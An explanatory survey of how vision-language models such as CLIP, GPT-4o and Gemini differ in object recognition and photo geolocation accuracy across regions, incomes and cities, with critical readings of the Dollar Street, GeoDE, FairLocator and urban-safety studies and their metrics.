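# Geographic disparities in multimodal model accuracy, and the role of pre-training data frequency

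## What the models do and what accuracy by place means

A vision-language model learns from images and text together. It can match a picture with a caption, sort pictures into named classes, describe a scene or answer a question about it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini use one whenever a user uploads a photograph. These models are more accurate on photographs from some cities, countries and regions than from others. The cause most often suspected is the training data, which comes mostly from the web, where there are far more pictures and text about some places than others.

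Chinatowns allow a fairly clean comparison between cities because they share much of their look, such as Chinese characters and red lanterns, wherever they are. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to identify the city in ten images of New York's Chinatown and ten of Johannesburg's. All of its answers for New York were right, compared with 57% for Johannesburg. Ten images per city is very few, and newer models have long overtaken GPT-4o, but the gap is large for such similar streets.

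### How a contrastive model matches images with text

Vision-language models come in two main designs. One, the contrastive model, gives an image and its caption similar vectors (lists of numbers) and gives mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*).

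CLIP has two parts. An image encoder $f$ turns an image $I$ into a vector, and a text encoder $g$ turns a text $T$ into a vector of the same length. The model then scales both vectors to length one:

$$x = \frac{f(I)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert}, \qquad y = \frac{g(T)}{\lVert g(T)\rVert}$$

The product $x \cdot y$ is the cosine similarity of image and text. It runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match.

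Training proceeds in batches of $N$ image-caption pairs; for CLIP, $N$ was 32,768. Each batch allows $N^2$ pairings of an image with a caption, of which only $N$ are real. The training procedure adjusts both encoders so that similarity rises for the real pairs and falls for the rest. In effect, each image poses a multiple-choice question with the batch's captions as the options, and each caption poses the same question about the images. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is

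$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that the model also learns. A small $\tau$ magnifies small differences in similarity. SigLIP, a later model of the same family, drops the multiple-choice format and treats each pairing separately as a match or a mismatch, but the two encoders and the similarity score work in the same way.

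Nobody labels which parts of a caption matter, so if the captions of photographs of slender concrete towers mostly contain the words "CN Tower", training will move the vectors of such photographs towards the vector of those words. The make-up of the data is therefore a plausible cause of differences in accuracy between places. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) documents large disparities between regions in three widely used datasets.

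Once trained, the model can classify images into categories for which nobody has given it labelled examples. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes down the possible class names and puts each into a short sentence such as "A photo of a dog." The sentence helps because captions are rarely a single word, and because a bare word can be ambiguous: a crane is a bird and also a machine. The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector $y_c$, and the model picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's:

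$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \; x\cdot y_c, \qquad p(c \mid I) = \frac{e^{x\cdot y_c/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{x\cdot y_k/\tau}}$$

The right-hand formula turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to one. It doesn't change which class wins.

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) gave SigLIP models photographs of landmarks and a list of the English names of 884 landmarks from 84 countries. A model trained only on images with English captions labelled a photograph of the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower, which stands in Toronto and has a similar shape, even though the Milad Tower was on the list.

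A very small difference in similarity can decide such a case. In an invented example, the photograph has a similarity of 0.31 with the CN Tower text and 0.29 with the Milad Tower text. If those are the only two names on the list and $\tau = 0.01$, the lowest value that CLIP's training allows, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. The 88% looks like high confidence, although the two texts fit the photograph almost equally well. The formula can also only return a name from the list, so a building whose name is missing gets the name of another.

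### How a generative model answers a question

Radford and colleagues had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but gave that up because it learned too slowly. Developers returned to generating text from images once they could attach an image encoder to a large language model that could already write. Most chatbots that accept pictures now work roughly this way, though the companies behind the leading ones disclose few details.

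In the common design, an image encoder, often one with contrastive training, cuts the picture into small patches and produces a vector for each. A further layer converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture and the user's question as one long input, and produces its answer piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text (a token, usually a word or part of one), given the image $I$, the question $q$ and the answer so far. The probability of a whole answer $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is the product of the steps:

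$$p(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid I, q, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

Here the model answers in free text rather than choosing from a list of classes, so it can name any city, decline to answer, or reply in the wrong format. Whoever scores the answers has to decide whether "Bangalore" counts as "Bengaluru". Huang and colleagues asked their models to go through eleven kinds of clue, including vegetation, licence plates, shop signs and the position of the sun, and then to give a continent, country, city and street. They removed the location data that cameras store in image files, so the models could use only the visible content.

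A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to why it gave its answer. Shown a street in Kano, Nigeria, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro listed tropical vegetation and possibly African architecture, reported no clearly visible plates or signs, and correctly answered Kano. None of these details singles out that city. James Hays, who has worked on the problem since 2008, told Georgia Tech (2026) that he believes the models recognise the place implicitly and look for supporting evidence afterwards, some of which they make up. So when a model gets Johannesburg wrong, its explanation may not reveal the cause.

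### Recognition and geolocation

Both designs can do two tasks that are easy to confuse. Recognition is naming the object, scene or attribute that an image shows. Geolocation is inferring from the visible content where someone took the picture. A contrastive model does recognition if the texts on its list name things, and geolocation if they name places. For a generative model, the task depends on the question.

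In recognition, a model has to label both a steel range in Oslo and a clay hearth in rural Burkina Faso as stoves, despite their different appearance. In geolocation, it uses such differences to infer where a photo was taken. A toothbrush on a bathroom shelf in Nairobi is easy to name but nearly impossible to place. Shop signs in Georgian script make a street in Tbilisi easy to place, at least to the country, but a model may still misname the bread in the baker's window.

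So a model can do worse on a region in one task without doing worse in the other. GPT-4o placed modern street scenes from Cape Town in San Diego and Nice, which doesn't suggest that it has trouble recognising a street. Correctly recognising what is in a picture can even lead a model to the wrong place. *HoloGeo* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph from Las Vegas in which an Eiffel Tower-like structure misleads models about the location. Landmarks involve both tasks, since anyone who can name the Milad Tower can look up that it is in Tehran. One would still expect some connection between the gaps, because the same image encoder feeds both tasks. Pouget and colleagues tested the two separately, since the connection has to be measured.

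In recognition, accuracy normally means the share of images given the right label. In geolocation, the answer may be a country, a city or a pair of coordinates. Researchers usually count coordinates as right if they fall within a set distance of the true location, so a model's accuracy can depend heavily on the distance chosen. *GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) lists the customary distances as 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 kilometres, roughly the scale of a street, a city, a region, a country and a continent.

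### Accuracy gaps and over-prediction

Huang and colleagues separate two forms of geographic bias. The first is the accuracy gap, which is the difference in percentage points between a model's accuracy on images from two places or groups of places. If a model is right on 90% of the photographs from one city and 60% of those from another, the gap is 30 points. The second is over-prediction, which means naming a place more often than it occurs in the test images. For example, a model over-predicts Sydney if it answers "Sydney" for half of a set of Australian photographs when a tenth of them come from Sydney.

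The overall accuracy of a model reveals neither. Take an invented test with 100 photographs from each of three cities, and four invented models that always name one of the three:

| Model | A right | B right | C right | A named | B named | C named | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70% |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70% |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 130 | 85 | 85 | 70% |
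| 4 | 96 | 66 | 48 | 170 | 76 | 54 | 70% |

The last column does not show how these models differ. Model 2 has an accuracy gap of 20 points between cities A and C, although it names each city exactly as often as it should. Model 3 has no accuracy gap, but whenever it is wrong about a photograph from B or C, it answers A. Model 4 has both problems and is wrong about more than half of the photographs from C.

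Overall accuracy hides even more of the difference between places when some have more photographs than others. A model that is right on 90% of 900 photographs from one city and 40% of 100 from another scores 85% overall, so the second city has little effect on the result. The formal measures that deal with this come later.

Over-predicting a place can inflate a model's accuracy for that place. A model that answered "Lagos" to every photograph from Nigeria would score 100% on Lagos and zero on the rest of the country. That high score would not show that the model could tell Lagos from Kano, so interpreting a city's accuracy also requires knowing how often the model named that city.

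Even a mild preference can also produce a lopsided set of answers. Suppose a model can tell that a photograph comes from Brazil but can't tell the city, and gives São Paulo a probability of 30% and every other city less. São Paulo is its best single guess, and may be a sensible one for any one photograph, but the model will make the same guess for every such photograph and never name another Brazilian city.

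### From matching photographs to asking a chatbot

Computers could estimate the location of ordinary photographs well before chatbots existed. *Geolocation*, a Georgia Tech lecture, starts with IM2GPS, which Hays and Alexei Efros published in 2008. Their program compared a photograph with six million geotagged pictures (pictures that carry coordinates) from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using hand-designed measures of colour, texture and layout, and estimated the location from the closest matches. In 2016 Google's PlaNet treated the problem as classification, dividing the globe into cells and training a neural network to pick one. A year later Nam Vo, Nathan Jacobs and Hays divided the world into 7,011 regions. Zhou and colleagues point out that matching needs a huge reference collection and that cells give only coarse locations. Later systems used the contrastive approach to give images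 and coordinates vectors in a shared space, much as CLIP does with images and captions.

General models, meanwhile, learned to geolocate photographs without being specifically trained to do so. Radford and colleagues listed geolocation among the tasks that CLIP learned during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and by 2026 Niccoli and colleagues reported that general models match specialised ones on standard tests. In October 2026, Postma and Ramalho tested current models on photographs that had never appeared online in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*. The best models narrowed down a location faster than a person could under some conditions, but none was reliable about the exact spot. The shift to general models matters for the study of bias because anyone could map the six million reference photographs in IM2GPS and see where coverage was thin, whereas the makers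 of the leading general models keep their training data secret.

### What is at stake

Gaps in recognition accuracy harm people whose surroundings the model handles badly. A blind person who points a phone at a kitchen shelf needs the right name for what is on it, and a trader who lists goods through an automatic tagging tool needs buyers to find them. If such a tool works less well in Ouagadougou than in Oslo, people in Ouagadougou can't learn that from the average score the developer announces.

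Geolocation is used in disaster response, forensics and checking images from wars. Postma and Ramalho, writing for Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts from public images, stress that a wrong location can lead to deaths in military settings. Gaps in accuracy make geolocation less helpful for some places, and over-prediction can misdirect help. For example, a model that assigns a photograph of a flooded provincial town to the capital points rescuers to the wrong city. Huang and colleagues also worry that users who repeatedly see the same famous cities in a model's answers will gradually give those cities even more weight. They base this concern on psychology and did not measure the effect. However, someone in hiding is safer when a model fails to place a photograph, and Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* describes the privacy risk when a model succeeds.

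## Recognising objects and scenes from different regions

Regional gaps in recognition predate vision-language models. Researchers first measured them in image classifiers, which have no text encoder and learn from labelled images to assign each new image to one of a fixed list of classes.

### Early findings, 2017 to 2019

ImageNet, a collection of web photographs with human-checked labels, was the standard dataset for training and testing image classifiers for most of the 2010s. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google, 2017) traced where the pictures in ImageNet and the newer Open Images came from. The team identified a country for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. Over 32% of these came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. China and India, which together have more than a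 third of the world's people, supplied 1% and 2% respectively. In ImageNet, about 45% of the pictures whose country the team could identify came from the United States.

They then tested classifiers trained on ImageNet and Open Images on pictures from elsewhere. Crowdworkers in Hyderabad, India, searched the web for pictures that matched given labels and showed a community they identified with. The ImageNet classifier tended to label bridegrooms in these pictures as chain mail armour. For a few labels, such as "infielder", a baseball position, the workers struggled to find any picture from their own community. The second test used web photographs from several countries. The Open Images classifier recognised American and Australian bridegrooms with high confidence, but its confidence varied much more for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. Some other classes showed little difference between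 countries.

Shankar and colleagues plotted the classifiers' confidence but gave no accuracy figures, so the size of the gap remained unknown. Their test may also understate the gap, because an image classifier helped select the web photographs and would have excluded pictures it could not recognise.

Two years later, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) measured the problem in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* They tested five commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and one model trained only on public data, using photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Human judges counted a system as right if any of its top five labels matched the item. All six systems did worse on poor homes. Their accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500. On average, the systems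 were also about 15 percentage points more accurate on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

All six systems gave "food" as their first label for a photograph of soap in a home in Nepal, and Microsoft's also suggested cheese, bread, cake and sandwich. For soap in a British home, the suggestions included sink, faucet and soap dispenser. DeVries and colleagues concluded that the same item can look different in a poorer home or appear in an unfamiliar setting, as when a toothbrush is kept in a house without a bathroom.

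### Dollar Street and GeoDE

Those photographs came from an early version of Dollar Street, a collection that the Gapminder foundation built to show how people live at different incomes. Professional and volunteer photographers took pictures of everyday items in people's homes. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) reports that the set now holds 38,479 images from 63 countries. Each comes with the household's monthly income, adjusted for household size and local prices, which ranges from $26.90 to $19,671. Researchers can therefore compare rich and poor homes in one country, or homes with similar incomes in different countries. Coverage is uneven, though, with 45 images from Canada and 4,704 from India.

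Dollar Street often labels things by what people use them for. A "refrigerator" may be a pot that keeps food cool, and "toilet paper" includes leaves, grass, newspaper and water. A model that labels a picture of newspaper "newspaper" is therefore marked wrong even though it recognised the object. This happens more often in images from poor homes, where people improvise more, so some of the measured gap comes from the labels. Annotators for *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) marked how each of 14,000 Dollar Street images differs from typical pictures of its class.

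For the other main test set, GeoDE, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid people to photograph specific objects. Working through the data company Appen, more than 4,500 people took 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, with roughly equal shares from Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. The instructions were to take new photographs of a single, well-lit object that filled at least a quarter of the frame, with no blur and nothing in front of it. Collecting images this way removes much of the difference that arises on the web because people in different places choose to upload different things, but it is expensive, at $1.08 an image.

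GeoDE has no income figures. Everyone who contributed had a phone that could run Appen's app, so the poorest homes are probably missing. Three or four countries supply most of the images for each region. The African images come mainly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and those for the Americas come mainly from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, with none from the United States or Canada. When too few pictures of stoves came in, the team explained that a stove was any electric, gas or induction cooking surface, which seems to rule out a wood-fired clay hearth. GeoDE is therefore the easier test, and accuracy gaps should be smaller on it than on Dollar Street.

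### CLIP's accuracy by region

Ramaswamy and colleagues gave a small version of CLIP the names of the 40 objects and had it classify every image. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ImageNet pictures of 38 of the objects. The figures are the percentage of images each model got right.

| Region | CLIP | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 85.8 | 69.9 |
| Americas | 84.4 | 68.6 |
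| West Asia | 84.0 | 69.4 |
| Southeast Asia | 81.9 | 67.3 |
| East Asia | 79.9 | 63.3 |
| Africa | 78.7 | 62.7 |

CLIP was far more accurate than the classifier in every region, but both models had a gap of about seven points between Europe and Africa. East Asia ranked second to last for both. Household poverty is unlikely to explain that result, because the region's pictures come mainly from China, Japan and South Korea.

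Accuracy on individual objects varied much more between regions. CLIP recognised over 88% of fences in Europe but only 60% in Africa and 59% in Southeast Asia. It recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia. To see whether chance could produce such differences, Ramaswamy and colleagues randomly split each object's images into six groups, 500 times, and recorded how much accuracy varied between the groups. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in the best or worst region fell outside the range that covered 95% of the random results. This was still true of 21 objects under a stricter threshold that allowed for testing 40 objects at once.

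Some objects were hard everywhere. CLIP recognised only 37% of dustbins and 54% of medicines overall, so accuracy can depend far more on the object than on the region. The seven-point regional gap is an average over 40 objects that Ramaswamy and colleagues deliberately chose because they expected them to look different around the world, so it is not an estimate of CLIP's regional gap on photographs in general.

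### CLIP's performance by income

Nwatu and colleagues tested CLIP on Dollar Street, splitting the images into four groups of roughly equal size by household income. They measured the cosine similarity between each image and its own label. For the smallest of three CLIP models, the similarity averaged 0.233 in the poorest group (up to $195 a month) and 0.256 in the richest (from $2,001). The two larger models scored higher in every group, but they also scored lower on the poorest group than on the richest. In all three models, the average rose with income up to the upper-middle group and was no higher in the richest group.

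Small differences like these can change which name the model chooses, as with the Milad Tower and the CN Tower. Nwatu and colleagues measured the effect by having CLIP search Dollar Street, ranking every image by its similarity to a label such as "toilet". If the collection contains 100 pictures of toilets, recall is the share of those pictures that appear in the top 100. Across all labels, CLIP failed to retrieve 86.5% of the images from the poorest group. For toilet paper, recall rose from 7.3% in the poorest group to 36.7%, 69.9% and then 86.5% in the richest.

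These figures measure search results rather than classification accuracy, and they exaggerate how badly CLIP would classify the same pictures. The search ranks pictures from all the homes together. CLIP could match a picture of a latrine in a poor home to "toilet" more closely than to any other available name and still leave it out of the top 100, because 100 other pictures matched the word more closely. Labels such as "toilet paper" for a leaf add to the exaggeration, and Nwatu and colleagues write that one would expect CLIP to do poorly on their examples of this. Other scores are too high, because CLIP matched pictures of poor homes well with "get water" whenever a lake or a puddle was visible.

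Still, 137 of the 199 labels with pictures from all four income groups showed a similar trend. Seven of the ten countries with the lowest recall are in Africa, and those seven have low average incomes in Dollar Street. Because poor homes and African homes overlap so much in the dataset, differences between continents partly reflect differences in income.

### Whether better models narrowed the gap

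Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, tested whether such gaps shrink as models improve. They studied 98 models, from small classifiers to CLIP models trained on 2 billion captioned images. They compared each model's accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on Dollar Street and GeoDE, and measured the gap as the difference in accuracy between the best region, Europe, and the worst, Africa.

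Progress on ImageNet carried over only weakly to Dollar Street, a dataset of objects in people's homes. For every point that models gained on ImageNet, they gained about 0.53 points on Dollar Street, compared with an average of 1.44 points on three harder variants of ImageNet with sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual poses.

As models improved, accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, and the gap widened from 5.4 points among the weakest models to 19.1 among the strongest. On GeoDE, the regions improved at similar rates, and ImageNet score did not predict the size of the gap. ResNets, a family of classifiers from the mid-2010s, had an average gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model had gaps of 17.0 and 6.5 points.

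Richards and colleagues describe the accuracy gap between regions on Dollar Street as tripling between early models and the best ones of their day. This can be misread as a trend over time, but they ordered the models by ImageNet accuracy rather than release date, and some of the weaker models are recent networks designed to be small enough for phones. Models with low accuracy everywhere also have little room for a large gap in percentage points. Comparing ResNets with CLIP is more informative about progress over time, and there the gap grew by 2.5 points on Dollar Street and 1.5 on GeoDE. There is strong evidence that better models failed to close the gap, but weaker evidence that they made it much worse.

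Scoring is another complication, because a classifier trained on ImageNet can only answer with one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and someone has to decide which of them count as right for each Dollar Street label. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, lists the pairings, and some are rough. "Light source" becomes "table lamp", "home" becomes "manufactured home" and "drinking water" becomes "water bottle". A classifier that correctly identifies a candle therefore gets no credit for finding a light source. This probably lowers scores most for poor homes. Rough pairings can't explain the whole gap, however, because the CLIP models used the original labels and the best of them still had a gap of 17 points.

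Neither larger models nor more training data reduced the gap. On average both seemed to widen it slightly, although the error bars were too wide to establish a trend. Of several training methods meant to make models more robust, only AugMix, which distorts and blends the training images, reduced the gap on both sets, by 1.9 points on GeoDE and 0.9 on Dollar Street. DINOv2, a mid-sized model that Meta trained on an automatically curated collection of pictures without captions, had the smallest GeoDE gap, at 2.5 points, but its gap on Dollar Street remained large.

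Richards and colleagues used part of Dollar Street to retrain only a classifier's last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into a label. Accuracy on the rest of Dollar Street rose from 23% to 77%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. On GeoDE, which contributed no training images, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. Since the rest of the network stayed the same, it must already have captured much of what distinguishes these objects in African homes. But some of the improvement probably comes from retraining the model with Dollar Street's own labels instead of the rough ImageNet equivalents.

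These results all cover models from 2023 or earlier. A limited search found no scores by region for any 2025 or 2026 model on Dollar Street or GeoDE. Today's chatbots are far more capable than the CLIP models in these tests, but given the history above, their regional gaps may not have closed.

### Judging the safety of streets in 56 cities

City-level evidence exists for newer models, but on a different task, which is recognising a subjective attribute of a scene. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) showed street photographs from 56 cities to four generative models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and asked whether each area was "Safe" or "Unsafe".

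The correct answers came from Place Pulse 2.0, an online project in which volunteers compared two street images from 2007 to 2012 and picked the one that looked safer. TrueSkill, an algorithm Microsoft developed to rank video game players by their wins and losses, turned these choices into a score for each image. Beneduce and colleagues kept the 1,530 images with at least 22 safety votes, since scores based on fewer are unstable. They split the images at the median score and labelled the upper half Safe and the lower half Unsafe. Unsafe therefore means that a street looked less safe to volunteers than the median street in the set, whatever its crime rate.

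They scored the models with a measure called Safe-F1. It combines precision $P$, the share of a model's "Safe" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the Safe images that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They computed this for each city and averaged it over 45 cities in the Global North (broadly, richer countries) and 11 in the Global South.

| Model | Global North | Global South | Gap in points |
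|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 71.2 | 41.8 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 73.8 | 51.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.4 | 50.6 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.3 | 50.6 | 22.7 |

These gaps are much larger than CLIP's overall gap of about seven points on GeoDE, and they remain after excluding cities with fewer than 15 images. But they are poor evidence that the models understand southern streets less well, because all four models heavily favour the label "Safe". GPT-5.1 called only 19% of the images Unsafe, although about half carried that label. This bias causes more errors in cities where fewer images are labelled Safe, and the volunteers rated southern cities as less safe on average. Beneduce and colleagues give this as a main reason for the gap.

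Safe-F1 depends strongly on the share of a city's images that are Safe. If that share is $s$, a program that labels every image "Safe" has a precision of $s$ and a recall of 1, so its Safe-F1 is $2s/(1+s)$. In Sydney, where 84% of the images are Safe, the program would score 91, the same as GPT-5.1. In Belo Horizonte, Brazil, where only 2 of 27 images are Safe, it would score 14, while GPT-5.1 scored 40. Averaged over the cities, the program would score about 69 in the North and 36 in the South, a wider gap than any of the four models has.

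Plain accuracy gives a very different result. For GPT-5.1, it averages roughly 65% in both the North and the South, calculated from the precision, recall and share of Safe images that Beneduce and colleagues report for each city. This average leaves out Mexico City, where no image is Safe. The share of images that all four models misclassify is also similar, at 24.2% in the North and 24.4% in the South. Many of these images show streets that the volunteers scored just below the median, where the line between Safe and Unsafe is close to arbitrary.

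The human ratings may be skewed as well. Most of the volunteers were from the Global North, and many had probably never visited the cities they were judging. Their votes label 69% of the images from Atlanta as Safe, compared with 32% from Tokyo and 18% from Kyoto, although both Japanese cities have far less violent crime. Safe-F1 therefore partly measures agreement with a mostly northern audience about what a safe street looks like. A model that judged a street in Gaborone as its residents do could lose points. Checking this would take ratings of the same images by residents of each city, which Place Pulse does not provide.

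## Telling where a photograph was taken

The most detailed comparison of geolocation between cities uses FairLocator, a set of 1,200 Google Street View images from 111 cities in 43 countries. It comes from *AI Sees Your Location* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper with the Chinatown test. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and two smaller models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.2 11B and LLaVA 1.6 13B. They took ten images from random points near the centre of each city and ran each model three times on each image.

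The images form two sets of 600. The Depth set covers the ten most populous cities in each of six countries and tests whether a model can tell apart cities in the same country. The Breadth set covers 60 of the world's most populous cities, with at most two from any country, and allows comparisons between regions.

On a sample of 100 images, Gemini named the right city 64.3% of the time and GPT-4o 63.3%, compared with 1.7% for university students. Most of the students said they were purely guessing.

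### Over-predicted cities

Each city supplies a tenth of its country's images in the Depth set, but the models named some cities far more often than that. GPT-4o gave "Lagos" as 131 of its 300 answers for the Nigerian images (43.7%), and Gemini gave "São Paulo" as 181 of its 300 answers for the Brazilian images (60.3%). With ten images per city and three answers per image, at most 30 answers could correctly name any one city, so at least 101 of the Lagos answers and 151 of the São Paulo answers were wrong. GPT-4o never named two of the Nigerian cities, Nnewi and Uyo.

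GPT-4o and Gemini both recognised the country in about 95% of the photographs from Brazil, but GPT-4o named the right city for 47.7% of them and Gemini for only 21.0%. Since both models saw the same images, a lack of detail in the photographs can't fully explain Gemini's errors.

The table gives the percentage of answers that named the right city. It includes a small version of CLIP, which had an easier task because it chose from the 111 city names in FairLocator. Random choice would be right 0.9% of the time.

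| Country | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.2 11B | LLaVA 1.6 13B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.0 | 57.7 | 43.0 | 6.3 | 34.0 |
| India | 47.0 | 49.3 | 37.3 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| Australia | 45.0 | 54.3 | 24.3 | 0.7 | 14.7 |
| Brazil | 47.7 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Russia | 23.7 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 1.7 | 18.0 |
| Nigeria | 22.0 | 14.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 |

Every model did best on the United States. Among the other countries, accuracy didn't follow wealth. India is much poorer per person than Russia, yet all four generative models were more accurate on Indian cities. CLIP did worst on India, so the Indian images aren't easier for every model.

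Huang and colleagues summarise over-prediction with a measure called normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of a model's answers that name city $i$, and $n$ is the number of different cities it named. A score of 1 means the model named all of those cities equally often, and a score near 0 means it almost always named the same one. Gemini scored 0.53 for Nigeria and 0.80 for the United States.

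This measure can mislead, because $n$ leaves out cities that the model never named. A model that answered "Lagos" half the time and "Abuja" half the time would get the maximum score of 1. Wrong answers scattered around the world also raise the score. LLaVA had the highest entropy of the four models for Australia, at 0.78, although it got less than 1% of the Australian cities right. Its most frequent answer for Australia was New York.

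The abstract gives Sydney as an example of a city that models consistently over-predict. GPT-4o in particular over-predicted Sydney, whereas Gemini's most frequent answer for the Australian images was Brisbane and Llama's was Melbourne.

### Gaps between groups of cities

For the Breadth set, Huang and colleagues grouped the cities by wealth, population and United Nations regional group. They counted cities with more than 10 million people as populous. The Western European and Others group also takes in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia. These are the percentages of answers that named the right city:

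| Group of cities | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.2 11B | LLaVA 1.6 13B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed | 72.8 | 62.5 | 39.7 | 20.2 | 48.8 |
| Developing | 64.3 | 61.7 | 33.2 | 7.7 | 41.7 |
| Populous | 76.2 | 68.6 | 45.6 | 19.3 | 52.4 |
| Less populous | 61.1 | 57.5 | 28.5 | 6.9 | 38.5 |
| Western Europe and Others | 82.6 | 71.9 | 44.4 | 27.0 | 56.5 |
| Eastern Europe | 75.0 | 66.7 | 51.7 | 6.7 | 50.0 |
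| Latin America and Caribbean | 73.3 | 66.3 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 44.9 |
| Asia and Pacific | 64.2 | 56.5 | 36.8 | 11.1 | 42.2 |
| Africa | 55.8 | 62.2 | 24.2 | 7.2 | 37.4 |

On average, the gap is 7.1 points between developed and developing cities, 13.9 between populous and less populous ones, and 19.1 between "Western Europe and Others" and Africa.

The abstract gives larger figures for the first two, a drop of 12.5% for less developed areas and 17.0% for sparsely populated ones. These are the largest drops for any single model, not averages. LLaVA's gap between developed and developing cities was 12.5 points, while Gemini's was only 0.8. Llama's gap between populous and less populous cities was 17.1 points, against 11.1 for Gemini. The term "sparsely populated" is also strange, because even the less populous cities are among the largest in the world.

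The way Huang and colleagues sorted cities by wealth is doubtful too. They called a city developed if it was among the 50 with the most millionaires, but that number depends on a city's size as well as its wealth. For example, a city of 20 million people where one in 200 is a millionaire has 100,000 millionaires, twice as many as a city of 500,000 where one in ten is. Yet the typical street probably looks richer in the smaller city.

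The models did better on populous cities, so some of the seven-point gap may be an effect of population. But putting large, mostly poor cities in the developed group could also hide a wider gap between rich and poor places. The paper concludes that population matters more than wealth, but this way of sorting cities can't separate the two. Income per person would have been a better measure of wealth.

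The regional groups also differ greatly in size. The percentages imply that Eastern Europe has only two cities in the Breadth set, compared with 12 for Africa and 27 for Asia and the Pacific, so its average is weak evidence about the region as a whole.

The Breadth set probably makes the models look better than they are, because it has only one or two very large cities per country. A model that recognises the country in a photograph and always names its largest city will often be right on the Breadth set but do badly on the Depth set. Gemini recognised the country about equally often in both sets (86.2% in Depth and 84.6% in Breadth), but its city accuracy was 35.4% in Depth and 61.9% in Breadth. The 37.4% average for Africa therefore applies to some of the continent's largest cities, and accuracy on smaller ones is probably lower. The four models averaged 10.7% on the ten Nigerian cities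 in the Depth set.

The size of the errors also differs by region. Gemini's answers were off by an average of 118 km for Western Europe and Others and 1,071 km for Africa. These averages depend heavily on how often a model fails to name a place, because Huang and colleagues counted an "unknown" answer as an error of 20,015 km, the greatest possible distance on Earth. Failing to answer for one image in 20 adds about 1,000 km to a model's average.

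They also describe a bias in which models place modern streets in rich countries and run-down or rural scenes in poor ones. They give examples but no counts. Llama mistook a tidy street in Brasília for Sydney, and high-rises in the Russian city of Krasnoyarsk for New York. Other examples don't fit the pattern well. Gemini mistook a more rural-looking view of Madrid for Seville, which is in the same rich country.

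### The effect of the photograph itself

To check whether the models had memorised Street View images, Huang and colleagues also tested photographs they had taken in six cities and never put online. GPT-4o identified Shanghai in 36.7% of its answers for Street View images and 93.3% for the team's own photographs. Gemini's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 70.0% for Shanghai but fell from 80.0% to 47.6% for Mexico City.

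Memorised images can't explain such good results on unpublished photographs. Huang and colleagues suggest that their own pictures were easier to locate because they showed a wider view with more context. Changing the type of photograph shifted GPT-4o's accuracy on one city by 57 points, more than twice the gap between its accuracy on Africa and on the "Western Europe and Others" group. A fair comparison between regions therefore needs similar photographs from each.

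*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger regional gap, but without that safeguard. Its test, EarthWhere, includes 310 photographs from videos in which people work out a location step by step. The 122 from YouTube mainly show European and American countries, and the 188 from the Chinese video site Bilibili mainly show China.

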